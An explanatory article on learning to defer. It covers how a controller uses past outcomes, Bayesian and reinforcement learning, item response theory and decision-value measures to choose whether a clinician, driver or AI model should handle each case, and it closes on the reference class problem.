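# Learning who is competent to decide in which situation

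## Choosing who should decide

Learning who is competent to decide means using the results of past decisions to work out which person or machine should make the next one. The problem arises wherever a human and an automated system can both do a job and neither is better at every part of it. Philosophers, statisticians and psychologists have long studied parts of it as the question of when to trust an expert. Machine learning researchers use several names for it, including delegation, triage and *learning to defer*. To defer is to pass a case to another party instead of deciding it.

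In a hospital, for example, either a clinician or a diagnostic model might read a chest scan. A *controller*, which may be a person or software, sends each scan to one of the two. Most scans are routine, but a few are unusual because the patient has a rare disease or an old implant, or was lying at an odd angle. Whoever receives the scan gives a diagnosis, and weeks later a biopsy or the course of the illness shows what the patient had.

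For every scan, the controller records the situation (the features of the case available before the decision, here just "routine" or "unusual"), the assignment (who got the scan) and, eventually, the outcome (whether the diagnosis was right). This stored history is the *track record*. The controller uses it to infer each party's *reliability*, meaning how often that party decides correctly in a given kind of situation. In this hospital there are four unknown reliabilities, one for each party on each kind of scan. The track record never includes the diagnosis the clinician would have made for a scan that went to the model.

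Suppose the controller tosses a coin for each of its first 1,000 scans, and the two parties happen to get the same mix:

| | Model | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Routine scans | 432 right of 450 (96%) | 414 right of 450 (92%) |
| Unusual scans | 28 right of 50 (56%) | 45 right of 50 (90%) |
| All scans | 460 right of 500 (92.0%) | 459 right of 500 (91.8%) |

Either the model or the clinician alone would diagnose about 920 of the next thousand scans correctly. If the controller sends routine scans to the model and unusual ones to the clinician, the expected number rises to about 954.

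The percentages for routine and unusual scans are *conditional probabilities*, meaning the chance of one thing given that another holds. To calculate one, the controller discards every case in which the condition fails and finds how often the first thing happens in the rest. The chance that the model is right given an unusual scan, written P(right | model, unusual), is 28/50, or 0.56, so the chance that it is wrong given an unusual scan is 44%. The chance that a scan was unusual given that the model got it wrong is different. It is 55%, since 22 of the model's 40 errors were on unusual scans. The controller needs the 44%, because the kind of scan is available when it makes the assignment and the error can be detected only afterwards.

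A near-tie in overall accuracy between an AI and human experts can occur in real data. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) reports that, on real readings of 324 chest X-rays, an AI system alone was 92.0% accurate and radiologists alone were 91.9% accurate. The AI did better on some of the 14 conditions and worse on others. The researchers trained a software router to choose, for each case, between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who could see the AI's output. Radiologists who saw that output on every case were 92.3% accurate. The router achieved 97.5% accuracy while sending 38.2% of cases to a human.

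That figure deserves some caution. When Sun and colleagues let the router choose only between the AI and an unaided radiologist, as in the hospital's choice above, it scored 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. They suspect that it had fitted quirks of a small data set. They also had to pool the readings of up to ten radiologists into one composite reader, so the result doesn't describe any actual clinician. On two larger collections the two-way router beat both parties (95.0% against 91.0% and 90.2% on one of them), but there the researchers simulated the AI's answers. Sorting cases can clearly improve results, but it is still hard to say by how much in a working hospital.

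### Updating on one outcome at a time

A controller rarely starts with a long record of past outcomes. Suppose a hospital buys a new model and does not know how accurate it is on unusual scans. The controller initially assigns equal probability to the model being strong (right 90% of the time) or weak (right 60% of the time). *Bayesian updating* revises the odds that the model is strong after each outcome, by multiplying them by how many times more likely that outcome is if the model is strong than if it is weak.

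If the model gets its first unusual scan right, the odds that it is strong rise from even to 3 to 2, or a probability of 60%, because a strong model is right one and a half times as often as a weak one. If it gets the scan wrong, the probability drops to 20%, because a weak model errs four times as often as a strong one. Three right diagnoses do not quite make up for one wrong one. After nine right and one wrong, in any order, the controller can be about 91% sure that the model is strong.

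All of these calculations require the controller to match each outcome to the decision-maker responsible for it. Whether it can depends on how the hospital organizes the work.

### Alone, advised or in sequence

When one party decides alone, each outcome is a direct observation of how that party performs in that situation. The main gap in the record is the answer the other party would have given.

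*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) recounts that learning to defer began in 2018, when Madras and colleagues set it up as a choice between a prediction from the model and one from the human expert, never both. Breast screening in Europe can now divide the work this way. Screening programmes there have two radiologists read every mammogram, although about 97% are normal. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained the first European certificate for an AI system that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. Every other mammogram still goes to at least one radiologist. Separate software monitors each site's cancer detection and recall rates and returns the site to full human reading if they move outside set limits, so it is a controller in the hospital's sense.

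Giving a party sole charge of some cases also means accepting that party's errors on them. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a proposal from a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations to send radiologists only the scans that the AI rates as high-risk. On past cases, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Accuracy alone cannot settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because it also depends on how much harm a missed cancer does and what else the radiologists would do with their time.

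**One party advises and another decides.** The outcome now results from a *joint decision*, one whose content more than one party has influenced. A right answer may come from good advice, the clinician's own judgment, or both. To separate these contributions, the controller would have to know what the clinician would have decided without the advice, which a record of final answers does not include.

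*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes AI-assisted decision-making as a repeating cycle: a case arrives, the AI suggests an action, the human decides, and a reward follows that depends on the human's action but not directly on the suggestion. An experiment can measure the suggestion's effect by asking clinicians for a diagnosis before and after they see it. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports such an experiment, with 1,300 assessments of ear images. After AI support, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the clinician's correct first diagnosis had matched the AI's. A controller with only the final answers could not distinguish these errors from ones caused by bad advice.

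*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes advice as the usual way to combine AI with an expert, and identifies its weakness as the human's need to tell good advice from bad. The paper proposes that the human and the AI judge each case separately, with a human approving the final choice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that the value of advice depends on how much the human's and the AI's information overlaps, and on whether the human treats the AI's opinion as independent evidence when it partly repeats their own. When the overlap is large, the paper finds that a human with AI advice is never the best choice, so either the human or the AI should decide alone.

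A track record from one arrangement may therefore be a poor guide to another, and Vara's certificate is an example. The company's main published study covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists working with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 in the control group. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the study tested AI support for radiologists who still read the images and chose when to use it. The detection rate therefore measures radiologists and AI together, not how often the AI would clear a woman who has cancer if nobody else read her images. Vara also cites seven years of monitoring its system on every clinical case, which may be more direct evidence of that rate.

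**Several parties act in sequence.** Each decision changes the case the next party receives, so an early mistake may cause a later error or be hidden by a good later decision. The single final outcome is then the only evidence for judging every party and every step.

In the hospital, the model might mark a scan as urgent, a clinician order a second scan, and a specialist reach the wrong conclusion from it. The specialist may have misread a clear image, or the clinician may have ordered the wrong kind of scan. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how assigning credit gets harder in teams of language models. With one agent, credit for the result has to be assigned to the earlier steps. With several, it also has to be assigned to the right agent. If a coordinating program decides which agents to call, that choice needs credit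 or blame too. Likewise, the hospital's controller is partly responsible for the error if it sent the second scan to the wrong specialist.

### Reward and the credit-assignment problem

Bayesian updating needs explicit hypotheses about each party. *Reinforcement learning*, or learning from reward, does without them. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022), in *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation Between Error-Prone AI and Human Agents*, define it as a method for mapping situations to actions so as to get as much reward as possible. A common version, Q-learning, keeps one number for each pairing of situation and action and nudges it after every result:

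new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × reward

Here α, the learning rate, controls how much each outcome changes the value. If the value of "unusual scan, give it to the model" is 0.80, α is 0.1, and the reward is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, then a right diagnosis raises the value to 0.82 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.72. The controller usually gives a scan to whichever party has the higher value for that kind of scan. It must still sometimes choose the other party, partly to learn how well that party does, which is called *exploration*. If each decision leads to another, the formula adds to the reward a discounted estimate of the best value available from the next situation.

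The *credit-assignment problem* is to work out how far each party or step contributed to an outcome when one reward follows many decisions. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the classic statement of the problem in his 1961 essay *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. A chess program makes a vast number of internal choices before it wins or loses, and Minsky asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?"

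The simplest way to assign credit is to divide it equally, so that if a win took a million decisions, each gets a millionth of the credit. Minsky accepted that this works when the decisions are sufficiently independent of one another, but held that such systems solve only weak problems. As a warning, he described a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after a success made each instruction more likely to appear again. It took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that an instruction is useful only in combination with certain others, so credit has to go to groups of instructions that work together. A similar worry applies to a clinician and a model whose contributions depend on each other.

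Minsky and Allen Newell both proposed breaking the task into subgoals and rewarding the learner for reaching each one, instead of relying on the final result. Much recent work on language models still takes this approach. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys 56 methods for assigning credit, at levels from single steps to whole teams of agents. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) takes the approach furthest, using a general-purpose model to estimate the probability that each step of an episode made progress. The method needs no human labels for the steps. Agents trained this way on household and shopping tasks learned in far fewer rounds than agents trained with GRPO, a standard method that spreads one result over all the steps.

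This is much of what a controller needs when a task splits into steps that are each done by one party. It helps less when a clinician reaches a diagnosis after seeing the model's advice, because two parties then share a single step.

### "Capabilities" and "suitability"

*Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2023) describes a controller, called the manager, that has to learn for itself whether to hand a simulated car to a human or to an automated driver. Fog may blind one of them and a blocked sensor the other. The abstract states that "the manager must learn to attribute capabilities to suitability for decision-making", which here means connecting what each driver can perceive in the present conditions with whether that driver should drive.

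Fuchs and colleagues started the manager with no preference for human or machine, so it had to learn from results which driver fails in which conditions. Only one driver is in control at any moment, but a trip can contain many handovers and ends in a single reward, so Minsky's credit assignment problem arises again. They deliberately accepted this because rewarding each handover separately would have required someone to know beforehand which ones were good, and they wanted a method that needs little knowledge of driving. They acknowledge that the manager may therefore, in principle, need an enormous number of trips to learn.

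Their use of "suitability" is too narrow for a hospital. They looked for the driver who performs better and ignored the time and other resources that using either one takes. A hospital has to count these, because a clinician who spends an hour on routine scans has less time for unusual ones. There, a party's *suitability* for a decision has to mean that assigning it the decision gives the best expected result after counting those resources, while its *capability* is what it can do across a range of conditions.

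## Capability, reliability and suitability

Suppose a skilled driver enters thick fog. The driver's capability covers a range of conditions, so the fog doesn't change it. Reliability is specific to a kind of situation, and it is lower here because even good drivers make more mistakes in fog. Suitability also depends on who else could drive. If the fog also obscures the automated driver's camera view, and the car cannot safely stop, the human may still be the best choice.

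A learner driver has little capability but may be quite reliable on a straight, empty road in daylight. An expert is both capable and reliable there, but can still be the wrong choice if the learner would do nearly as well and a mountain road elsewhere needs the expert. In the hospital, costs can also make the less reliable option more suitable. Suppose that for some kind of scan the clinician is right 97% of the time and the model 96%, and that a right diagnosis is worth 100 units and a wrong one nothing. If the clinician's time costs 2 units a scan and the model costs almost nothing, the clinician yields 95 units per scan and the model about 96, so the model is more suitable. If the clinician's time cost only half a unit, the clinician would be more suitable.

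### Seat, shape and situation

The philosopher Ernest Sosa, who explains knowledge as success that comes from ability, divides a competence into three parts. He uses the example of a driver, which Carter quotes in *Virtue Epistemology, Enhancement and Control*. The *seat* is the skill in the driver's brain, nerves and body, which the driver keeps even while asleep or drunk. The *shape* is the driver's present state, meaning whether the driver is awake, sober and alert. The *situation* is the external conditions, such as the road surface and the light. The seat alone gives an innermost competence, the seat and shape together give an inner competence, and all three give a complete competence, which is the ability to drive well on this road now.

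Carter explains that the test for innermost competence is whether the person would drive reliably enough if in proper shape and properly situated, not how they drive on a slick road when short of oxygen. Capability corresponds roughly to this innermost competence, and reliability in a given kind of situation to complete competence. Suitability has no counterpart in Sosa's scheme, which describes one performer at a time and leaves out rivals and costs.

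The division is useful to a controller because each kind of failure has a different remedy. A driver who fails because of fog should get the wheel back when the fog lifts. One who fails from tiredness needs rest, and one who lacks the skill needs training or other work. In *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly*, Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling make a similar point about an archer who always misses when drunk. The archer is better described as being in the wrong shape than as having lost the skill, because sobering up takes hours and acquiring the skill took years. A track record that stores only "missed" cannot distinguish a lack of skill from the wrong shape, so the controller also has to store what it knows of the party's shape, such as how many hours a clinician had been on shift.

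Sosa also holds that competence comes in degrees and that the norms of each field set the threshold for it. An archer who hits the bull's-eye half the time may be very good, but a driver who arrives safely half the time is incompetent. A controller usually doesn't need such a threshold, because it only has to pick the better party for the case at hand. It needs one only to recognize cases where no available party is good enough to decide.

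Sosa calls a performance *apt* when it succeeds because of the performer's competence, so a success that comes from luck is not apt. A controller usually cannot tell from one outcome whether a correct diagnosis was apt. It can only collect enough cases of the same kind for luck to average out, which is why reliability is a rate.

When the controller chooses a reader for tonight's scans, it is predicting who will read them reliably. If a clinician reads more reliably after coffee or the stimulant modafinil, the prediction should include that, whatever the right view about credit. Here the controller should depart from Sosa, who denies that a drug-enhanced athlete's disposition to succeed is a competence at all. Carter finds this denial awkward when applied to thinking, because it implies that someone whose attention is sharper on modafinil gains no knowledge from it.

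In *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa* (2016), Sosa observes that an archer in a competition has almost no control over the distance, the light or the archer's own tiredness. The archer has to shoot when the turn comes. Clinicians and models often have just as little control over the cases they receive. A controller gives them some of the discretion that the archer lacks, because it can keep either party away from situations which that party handles badly.

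### Capability and reliability in machines

It is less obvious what it means for a machine to have an ability it is not showing. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", and they spend most of the paper defining "tried" without assuming that models are agents. They limit the account to *generic* capabilities. "Jian can hit a home run" is a generic claim, whereas "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" is specific. Benchmarks mostly support generic claims, but a controller that has to assign the next scan needs a specific one.

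How well a test result predicts performance at work depends on how closely the test resembles the work. Harding and Sharadin imagine someone called Kevin who says he can spot forged Ming vases. If his examiners use only Yuan vases, his success is evidence of his skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Similarly, a model's score on one hospital's scans is evidence of how it will perform on another hospital's scans only to the extent that the scans are alike.

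They also have to decide what counts as the model. They include its architecture and learned parameters, and treat the rest as background conditions: the program that splits text into units, the settings for sampling an answer, hidden instructions and content filters. In Sosa's terms, the parameters resemble a seat and much of the rest resembles a shape. But they allow that anything that stays fixed across every evaluation may as well count as part of the model. This broader definition suits a hospital, which assigns scans to an installed product rather than to parameters alone. If the supplier changes a setting, the old track record is that of a slightly different product.

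The word "reliability" has a wider meaning in some work on AI agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide it into four dimensions: consistency (whether the agent does the same thing when run again), robustness (whether it copes with faults and rewording), predictability (whether its confidence matches its success) and safety (how bad its failures are). The paper treats all four as separate from accuracy, and its measure of consistency shows why this separation matters to a controller.

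Two models with equal accuracy can need different management. Suppose each succeeds on 80% of a hundred tasks, but one always solves the same 80 and the other has an 80% chance on every task. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed, and averaging over tasks. The first model scores 1 and the second 0.36. A controller can learn which 20 tasks the first model fails and send them elsewhere. This doesn't work for the second model, which is equally likely to fail on any task. Running it repeatedly might help, since the majority answer from three runs is right about 90% of the time if its errors are independent.

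Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task in two benchmarks, one testing general assistance and the other simulating a customer-service desk. Accuracy had risen much faster than their overall reliability score. Models' confidence matched their success rates noticeably better than before, but consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models still did worse when someone merely reworded the instruction. The exact pace of improvement is uncertain because the study used only two benchmarks, and the customer-service one had only 26 usable tasks. The practical advice still seems sound: an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement for a person.

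### A weak party or a hard case

When a party fails, either the party was weak or the case was hard, and a success rate alone cannot say which. Designers of examinations have worked on this problem for decades under the name *item response theory*. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes its simplest form, the Rasch model, which puts ability and difficulty on one common scale:

P(success) = logistic(ability − difficulty) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

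If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The chance rises to 73% when ability exceeds difficulty by 1, to 88% when it does so by 2, and to 95% when it does so by 3. Ability minus difficulty is the *log-odds* of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

Suppose a second hospital sends unusual scans to its clinician, who is right 73% of the time, and routine ones to its model, which is right 88% of the time. In log-odds, the clinician's ability exceeds the difficulty of unusual scans by 1, and the model's ability exceeds the difficulty of routine scans by 2. We can't tell from this who is better, because nobody has measured how much harder the unusual scans are. Now suppose the clinician also reads some routine scans and gets 95% of them right, so the clinician's ability exceeds their difficulty by 3. The model's exceeds it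 by only 2, so the clinician is abler by 1. Unusual scans are harder than routine ones by 2, since the clinician's margin falls from 3 to 1. The formula also predicts that the model, which hasn't been tried on unusual scans, should get 50% of them right.

So the method needs some difficulty level that both parties have faced, or a chain of other parties linking them. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) uses the same formula to separate how well language models grade short answers from how hard each answer is to grade.

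The prediction of 50% depends on the assumption that one number can describe a party's ability. That assumption fails in the hospital example from the previous section. The Rasch formula requires the gap in log-odds between the model and the clinician to be the same on both kinds of scan, but the model is about 0.7 ahead on routine scans and about 2 behind on unusual ones. When the formula holds, one party is at least as good as the other on every case, so a controller designed only to maximize accuracy can assign every case to that party instead of sorting them.

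Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, set out a richer version that allows crossings. It represents ability as a list of numbers, and each case has its own weights for them. Routine scans might give more weight to matching common patterns, and unusual scans to reasoning from a patient's history. This version requires estimating more quantities from the same record.

Other extensions keep a single ability and describe the cases more fully. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) reviews two of them. One adds *discrimination*, how steeply the chance of success on a case rises with ability. The other adds a floor to that chance, originally for multiple-choice questions that a person can get right by guessing. The paper argues that any test where people may use AI also has a floor of this form, though for a different reason.

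In an example from *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), two language models have the same raw accuracy, 0.833, but quite different ability estimates. One model did better on the harder questions, which in this set also discriminated better, so its right answers counted for more. The plain Rasch formula would give both models the same estimate on a shared set of questions, because it uses only the number of right answers. On two real benchmarks, 23% and 31% of models moved more than ten places when ranked by estimated ability instead of accuracy.

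The amount of information a case provides about a party's ability also depends on how hard the case is for that party. Under the Rasch formula, a case with success chance P contributes P × (1 − P) units of information, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. A case the party has an even chance of getting right contributes 0.25 units, while one it gets right 96% of the time contributes about 0.04. A long record of routine successes is therefore weaker evidence of ability than its length suggests, because the controller needs about 104 of these easy cases to bring the standard error down to 0.5, compared with 16 of the even-chance cases.

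All of this assumes *local independence*, meaning that once ability is fixed, success on one case doesn't help predict success on another. If a faulty scanner causes the model to make forty errors in a week, those errors share a cause and the assumption fails. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems break such assumptions systematically. Exam theory treats a person's slips as random noise, but a language model's errors can shift with the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings or the text that came before it. Benchmarks usually ask each question in one fixed wording, so they measure ability plus an unknown effect of that wording. Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to state which theory of capability they are using, without concluding that any one is correct, because the same results can support different rankings under different theories.

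### Accuracy and added information

Even a perfect estimate of each party's reliability would not show whether a clinician who is less accurate than the model might still know things that the model does not. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with an invented example in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. An outcome is the sum of a recorded part, an unrecorded part and some noise. An algorithm has only the recorded part and estimates it precisely. An expert perceives both parts, but only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm can easily be the better forecaster, yet the expert's forecast contains information about the unrecorded part that no algorithm could extract from the records.

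To detect such information, Alur and colleagues start from the null hypothesis that there is none, meaning that the outcome Y and the expert's prediction Ŷ are independent given the recorded features X. In a hospital, this would mean that among patients with identical records, those the physician admitted turn out no sicker than those the physician sent home.

Their test pairs patients whose recorded features are identical or as close as possible. For each pair, a coin toss determines whether the physician's two decisions are swapped. The test then counts the errors in the altered data and repeats the random swaps many times. If the physicians used nothing beyond the record, their real decisions should do about as well as the swapped ones. If the real decisions beat nearly all the swapped versions, the physicians must have known something that distinguished the paired patients.

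Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with acute bleeding in the gut. A physician decides whether to admit each patient. A simple alternative to the physician's judgement is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score computed from nine features such as pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted admission as right if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and discharge as wrong if the patient died or came back to be admitted within 30 days.

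| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Decisions right | Of patients with a bad outcome, admitted | Of the rest, discharged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the physician chooses | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Those scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Those scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score is more accurate overall than the physicians, and at a cut-off of 1 it is almost as safe. Even so, the swapping test found strong evidence that the physicians had information beyond the record. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical features, swapping the two decisions would have made the results worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. In the other 956, it would have changed nothing, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. If the physicians had known no more than the record, the 44 affected pairs should have split about evenly. With only 100 pairs, the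 split was 5 to 1, which chance alone produces about 6% of the time, so the test needs a fair amount of data.

The relative severity of the two kinds of error makes no difference here. A harmful swap sends home the patient who needed a bed and admits the one who didn't, so it always creates one error of each kind.

The amount of extra information was modest. Randomly swapping decisions within those 1,000 pairs would have led to about 40 fewer right decisions among 2,000 patients. The information was also extra only relative to nine particular features, which did not include whether a patient takes blood thinners. A model that had this fact might close some of the gap. Alur and colleagues warn that the test assumes the expert's decision does not change the outcome, which in a hospital it often does, and that exact matches become rare when the record has many features. (Later work by Alur,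 Raghavan and Shah compares larger groups of cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart.) Still, the result shows that a physician can have something to add even when the score is more accurate.

### Information that changes the action

More information is useful to the hospital only if it leads somebody to act differently. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the choice of whether to carry an umbrella as an example. Carrying one on a dry day means a loss of 50, and getting caught in the rain without one means a loss of 100, so the umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain is above one third. A forecast that raises the chance from 10% to 25% is informative but doesn't change the decision to leave the umbrella at home. The paper therefore measures the value of a new signal by how much it could raise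 the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who can already use the existing decisions.

In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) define a score for individual cases called *boundary regret*. A model's belief about a case makes one action look best, and a human reading then changes that belief. Boundary regret is the expected reward of the new best action minus that of the model's original action, both calculated under the new belief. It is zero if the model's action is still best and positive if another action is now better.

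Suppose the model estimates that a patient has a 0.30 chance of disease, and the clinician's reading will change that estimate to 0.45 or 0.15 with equal probability. The hospital can treat the patient or not, and a wrong choice has a reward of zero. The table shows the expected reward of each action under two reward schemes.

| Chance of disease | Equal rewards (1 and 1): treat | Equal rewards: don't treat | Correct treatment earns 5: treat | Correct treatment earns 5: don't treat |
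|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (model alone) | 0.30 | **0.70** | **1.50** | 0.70 |
| 0.45 (after one reading) | 0.45 | **0.55** | **2.25** | 0.55 |
| 0.15 (after the other) | 0.15 | **0.85** | 0.75 | **0.85** |

Suppose the clinician's reading puts the chance that treatment is correct, p, at 0.45 half the time and 0.15 the other half. With equal rewards for correct decisions to treat and not to treat, treatment is best only when p is above 1/2. Both readings are below that, so the hospital withholds treatment either way and the reading is worth nothing. If a correct treatment earns 5 and a correct decision not to treat earns 1, treatment is best when 5p exceeds 1 − p, which is when p is above 1/6. The model alone would then treat. A reading of 0.45 doesn't change that decision, but after a reading of 0.15, not treating earns 0.85 on average and treating earns 0.75, so switching gains 0.10.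 This happens half the time, so the reading is worth 0.05 per case. If the clinician's time is worth more than that, in the same units, the case should stay with the model.

The clinician is equally informative under both schemes, which differ only in where the boundary lies. In both, the reading reduces the expected log-loss, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, from 0.61 to 0.56.

Shah and colleagues prove that the value of consulting the human always equals the average boundary regret, and they checked the proof by computer. The possible beliefs after the reading must average to the belief before it, as 0.45 and 0.15 average to 0.30. Sticking to the model's action therefore has the same average value with or without the reading, so any gain must come from cases where the reading makes another action better.

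Shah and colleagues then looked for the difference in real readings. Five radiologists had each judged 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, giving 25 reader–task pairs. For each pair, they took the majority verdict of the other four radiologists as the truth and combined the radiologist's answer with the probability from an image classifier. They ranked the X-rays once by how much the radiologist improved the prediction and once by boundary regret. A correlation near +1 would mean that the two rankings agree, so an audit of expertise would also identify the cases where consulting the radiologist is worthwhile.

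| Reward scheme | Treat above | Mean correlation | Pairs with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards | 1/2 | +0.477 | 25 of 25 |
| Correct treatment earns 5 | 1/6 | −0.051 | 15 of 25 |
| Correct non-treatment earns 5 | 5/6 | −0.112 | 0 of 7 |

With the same radiologists, classifier and images, the association is clear under equal rewards and negligible under the other two schemes. Shah and colleagues say the correlation inverts, which seems too strong. The correlation under the third scheme comes from only seven pairs, because in the other 18 no reading moved a belief across the boundary. When they repeated the analysis with six classifiers and eight radiologists, 240 pairs in all, the three correlations were +0.470, +0.196 and −0.056, so the second changed sign. The loss of association under the third scheme is better supported than any reversal. Even among the tenth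 of cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, 97.4% had zero boundary regret under that scheme. Treating colleagues' votes as the truth is another weakness, because a radiologist who is right against the majority counts as wrong.

The distinction affects which cases the radiologist reviews. With equal rewards and enough radiologist time for 10% of cases, choosing cases by boundary regret raised the average reward by 0.088 per case. Choosing those nearest the treatment threshold raised it by 0.074. Choosing those where the radiologist was expected to be most informative raised it by 0.046, only slightly more than the 0.039 from choosing at random. The advantage of boundary regret over the nearness rule almost vanished in the second scheme, and no method gained much in the third. A small decision tree trained directly on when to defer reached 0.080, so a controller may get most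 of the benefit without calculating boundary regret.

The method does need the right rewards. Shah and colleagues also selected cases for review as if correctly treating a patient and correctly withholding treatment were worth the same, then scored the results with correct treatment worth five times as much. At review budgets up to 20%, none of the selected cases would have been selected under the true rewards. Someone has to decide how much worse a missed disease is than an unnecessary treatment, and if they choose poorly, some group of patients loses human review without any obvious sign.

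The value of a reading also depends on which actions are available. Shah and colleagues assume a fixed list of actions, which had two entries in the example above. If the hospital could also order a further test for patients in the middle range, there would be more boundaries between actions, and a reading of 0.45 might be useful even under equal rewards.

### Potential and realised value

All these values assume that somebody uses the information perfectly. Boundary regret is therefore the most that a reading could be worth, and what a hospital gains depends on how well its staff and software use it. Shah and colleagues accept this limitation and call the quantity a ceiling. To reach it, a system has to elicit the reading properly, update the probability correctly and have people act on the result.

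The worked example shows how far a hospital can fall short of the best achievable reward. Correct treatment earns 5, and the model alone would treat. Perfect use of the clinician's reading adds 0.05 per case, all of it from withholding treatment when the reading is 0.15. If the clinician makes the final decision and sometimes withholds treatment at 0.45 too, each such mistake reduces the expected reward by 2.25 − 0.55 = 1.70, seventeen times what a correct withholding gains. If this happens in more than about 6% of the cases with that reading, consulting the clinician lowers the average reward. If the clinician treats only above 1/2, nobody gets treatment, and the average reward drops from 1.50 to 0.70.

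*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a general model of a human who receives advice from an AI. The realised benefit equals the value the advice would add for an ideal user, minus a penalty for how the human actually uses it. When the penalty exceeds that value, even informative advice makes decisions worse. One source of the penalty is double-counting evidence that the human and the AI share.

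The same paper shows that the ideal value of advice depends on more than how useful the AI is alone. The AI adds nothing if it merely repeats what the human knows, but the two can also be useless alone and valuable together. Suppose a disease has a prior chance of 10%, treatment requires more than 50%, and the clinician and the AI each have an independent finding that multiplies the odds by 5. Either finding alone raises the chance to 36%, too low to treat, but both together raise it to 74%. A controller that scored the clinician and the AI separately would rate neither as worth consulting.

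Evidence on realised value is mixed. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that human–AI teams perform worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. But in Guo and colleagues' own online experiment, people improved more over their unaided decisions when the AI had more information that complemented theirs. Potential value therefore seems somewhat informative about results but a poor predictor of their size.

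A positive score does not justify consulting anyone, as the objection says. The hospital would have to try the arrangement and measure the results. A score of zero is more useful, because if no reading the clinician might give would change the best action, then better training, a clearer screen or more obedient staff cannot make the reading improve that decision. This holds only if the probabilities are sound. When Shah and colleagues deliberately shifted the estimated beliefs in simulations, up to half of the cases with no value were scored as having some. A zero score also applies only to the current patient, and a reading that would not change this patient's treatment may still help the controller learn how well the clinician reads such scans.

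## What counts as the same situation

In the hospital, the model was right on 28 of its 50 unusual scans and the clinician on 45 of 50, but "unusual" covers rare diseases, old implants and awkward angles. Suppose that 20 of each party's 50 scans showed an implant, and that the model got 19 of those right and the clinician 17. On the other 30, the model would have got 9 right and the clinician 28. The controller has been sending every unusual scan to the clinician, but it might do better to send the scans with implants to the model. The difference on implants may be luck, though, because if two readers are each right 90% of the time, their numbers of correct answers on 20 scans would differ by two or more about 40% of the time.

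Reliability is a success rate over some group of cases, so it depends on how the controller groups cases. Philosophers have studied this dependence in both probability and justified belief.

### The reference class problem

Applied to a single scan, the argument runs as follows.

1. The controller wants the probability that the model will read tonight's scan correctly.
2. Tonight's scan happens once, so it has no success rate of its own. Only groups of past scans have one.
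3. The scan belongs to many groups. It shows an implant, for example, and it came from a portable machine.
4. The groups have different rates. The model might be right on 95% of implant scans and 70% of portable ones, and neither group contains the other.
5. The group that matches the scan in every known respect has few past cases or none.
6. So the record alone does not determine one probability.

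The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group that has reliable statistics. That doesn't help here, because the narrowest group is empty and the two broader ones have conflicting statistics.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this difficulty affects every account of probability that is informative enough to guide action, although many philosophers think it affects only those that define probability as frequency. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief still needs a reason to believe to degree 0.95 rather than 0.70. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) makes the same point about medical predictions for single patients. Hájek proposes treating all probabilities as conditional, so that "95% given an implant" and "70% given a portable machine" are both true and do not conflict.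 He concedes that this leaves open which of them to act on, which the controller needs to know.

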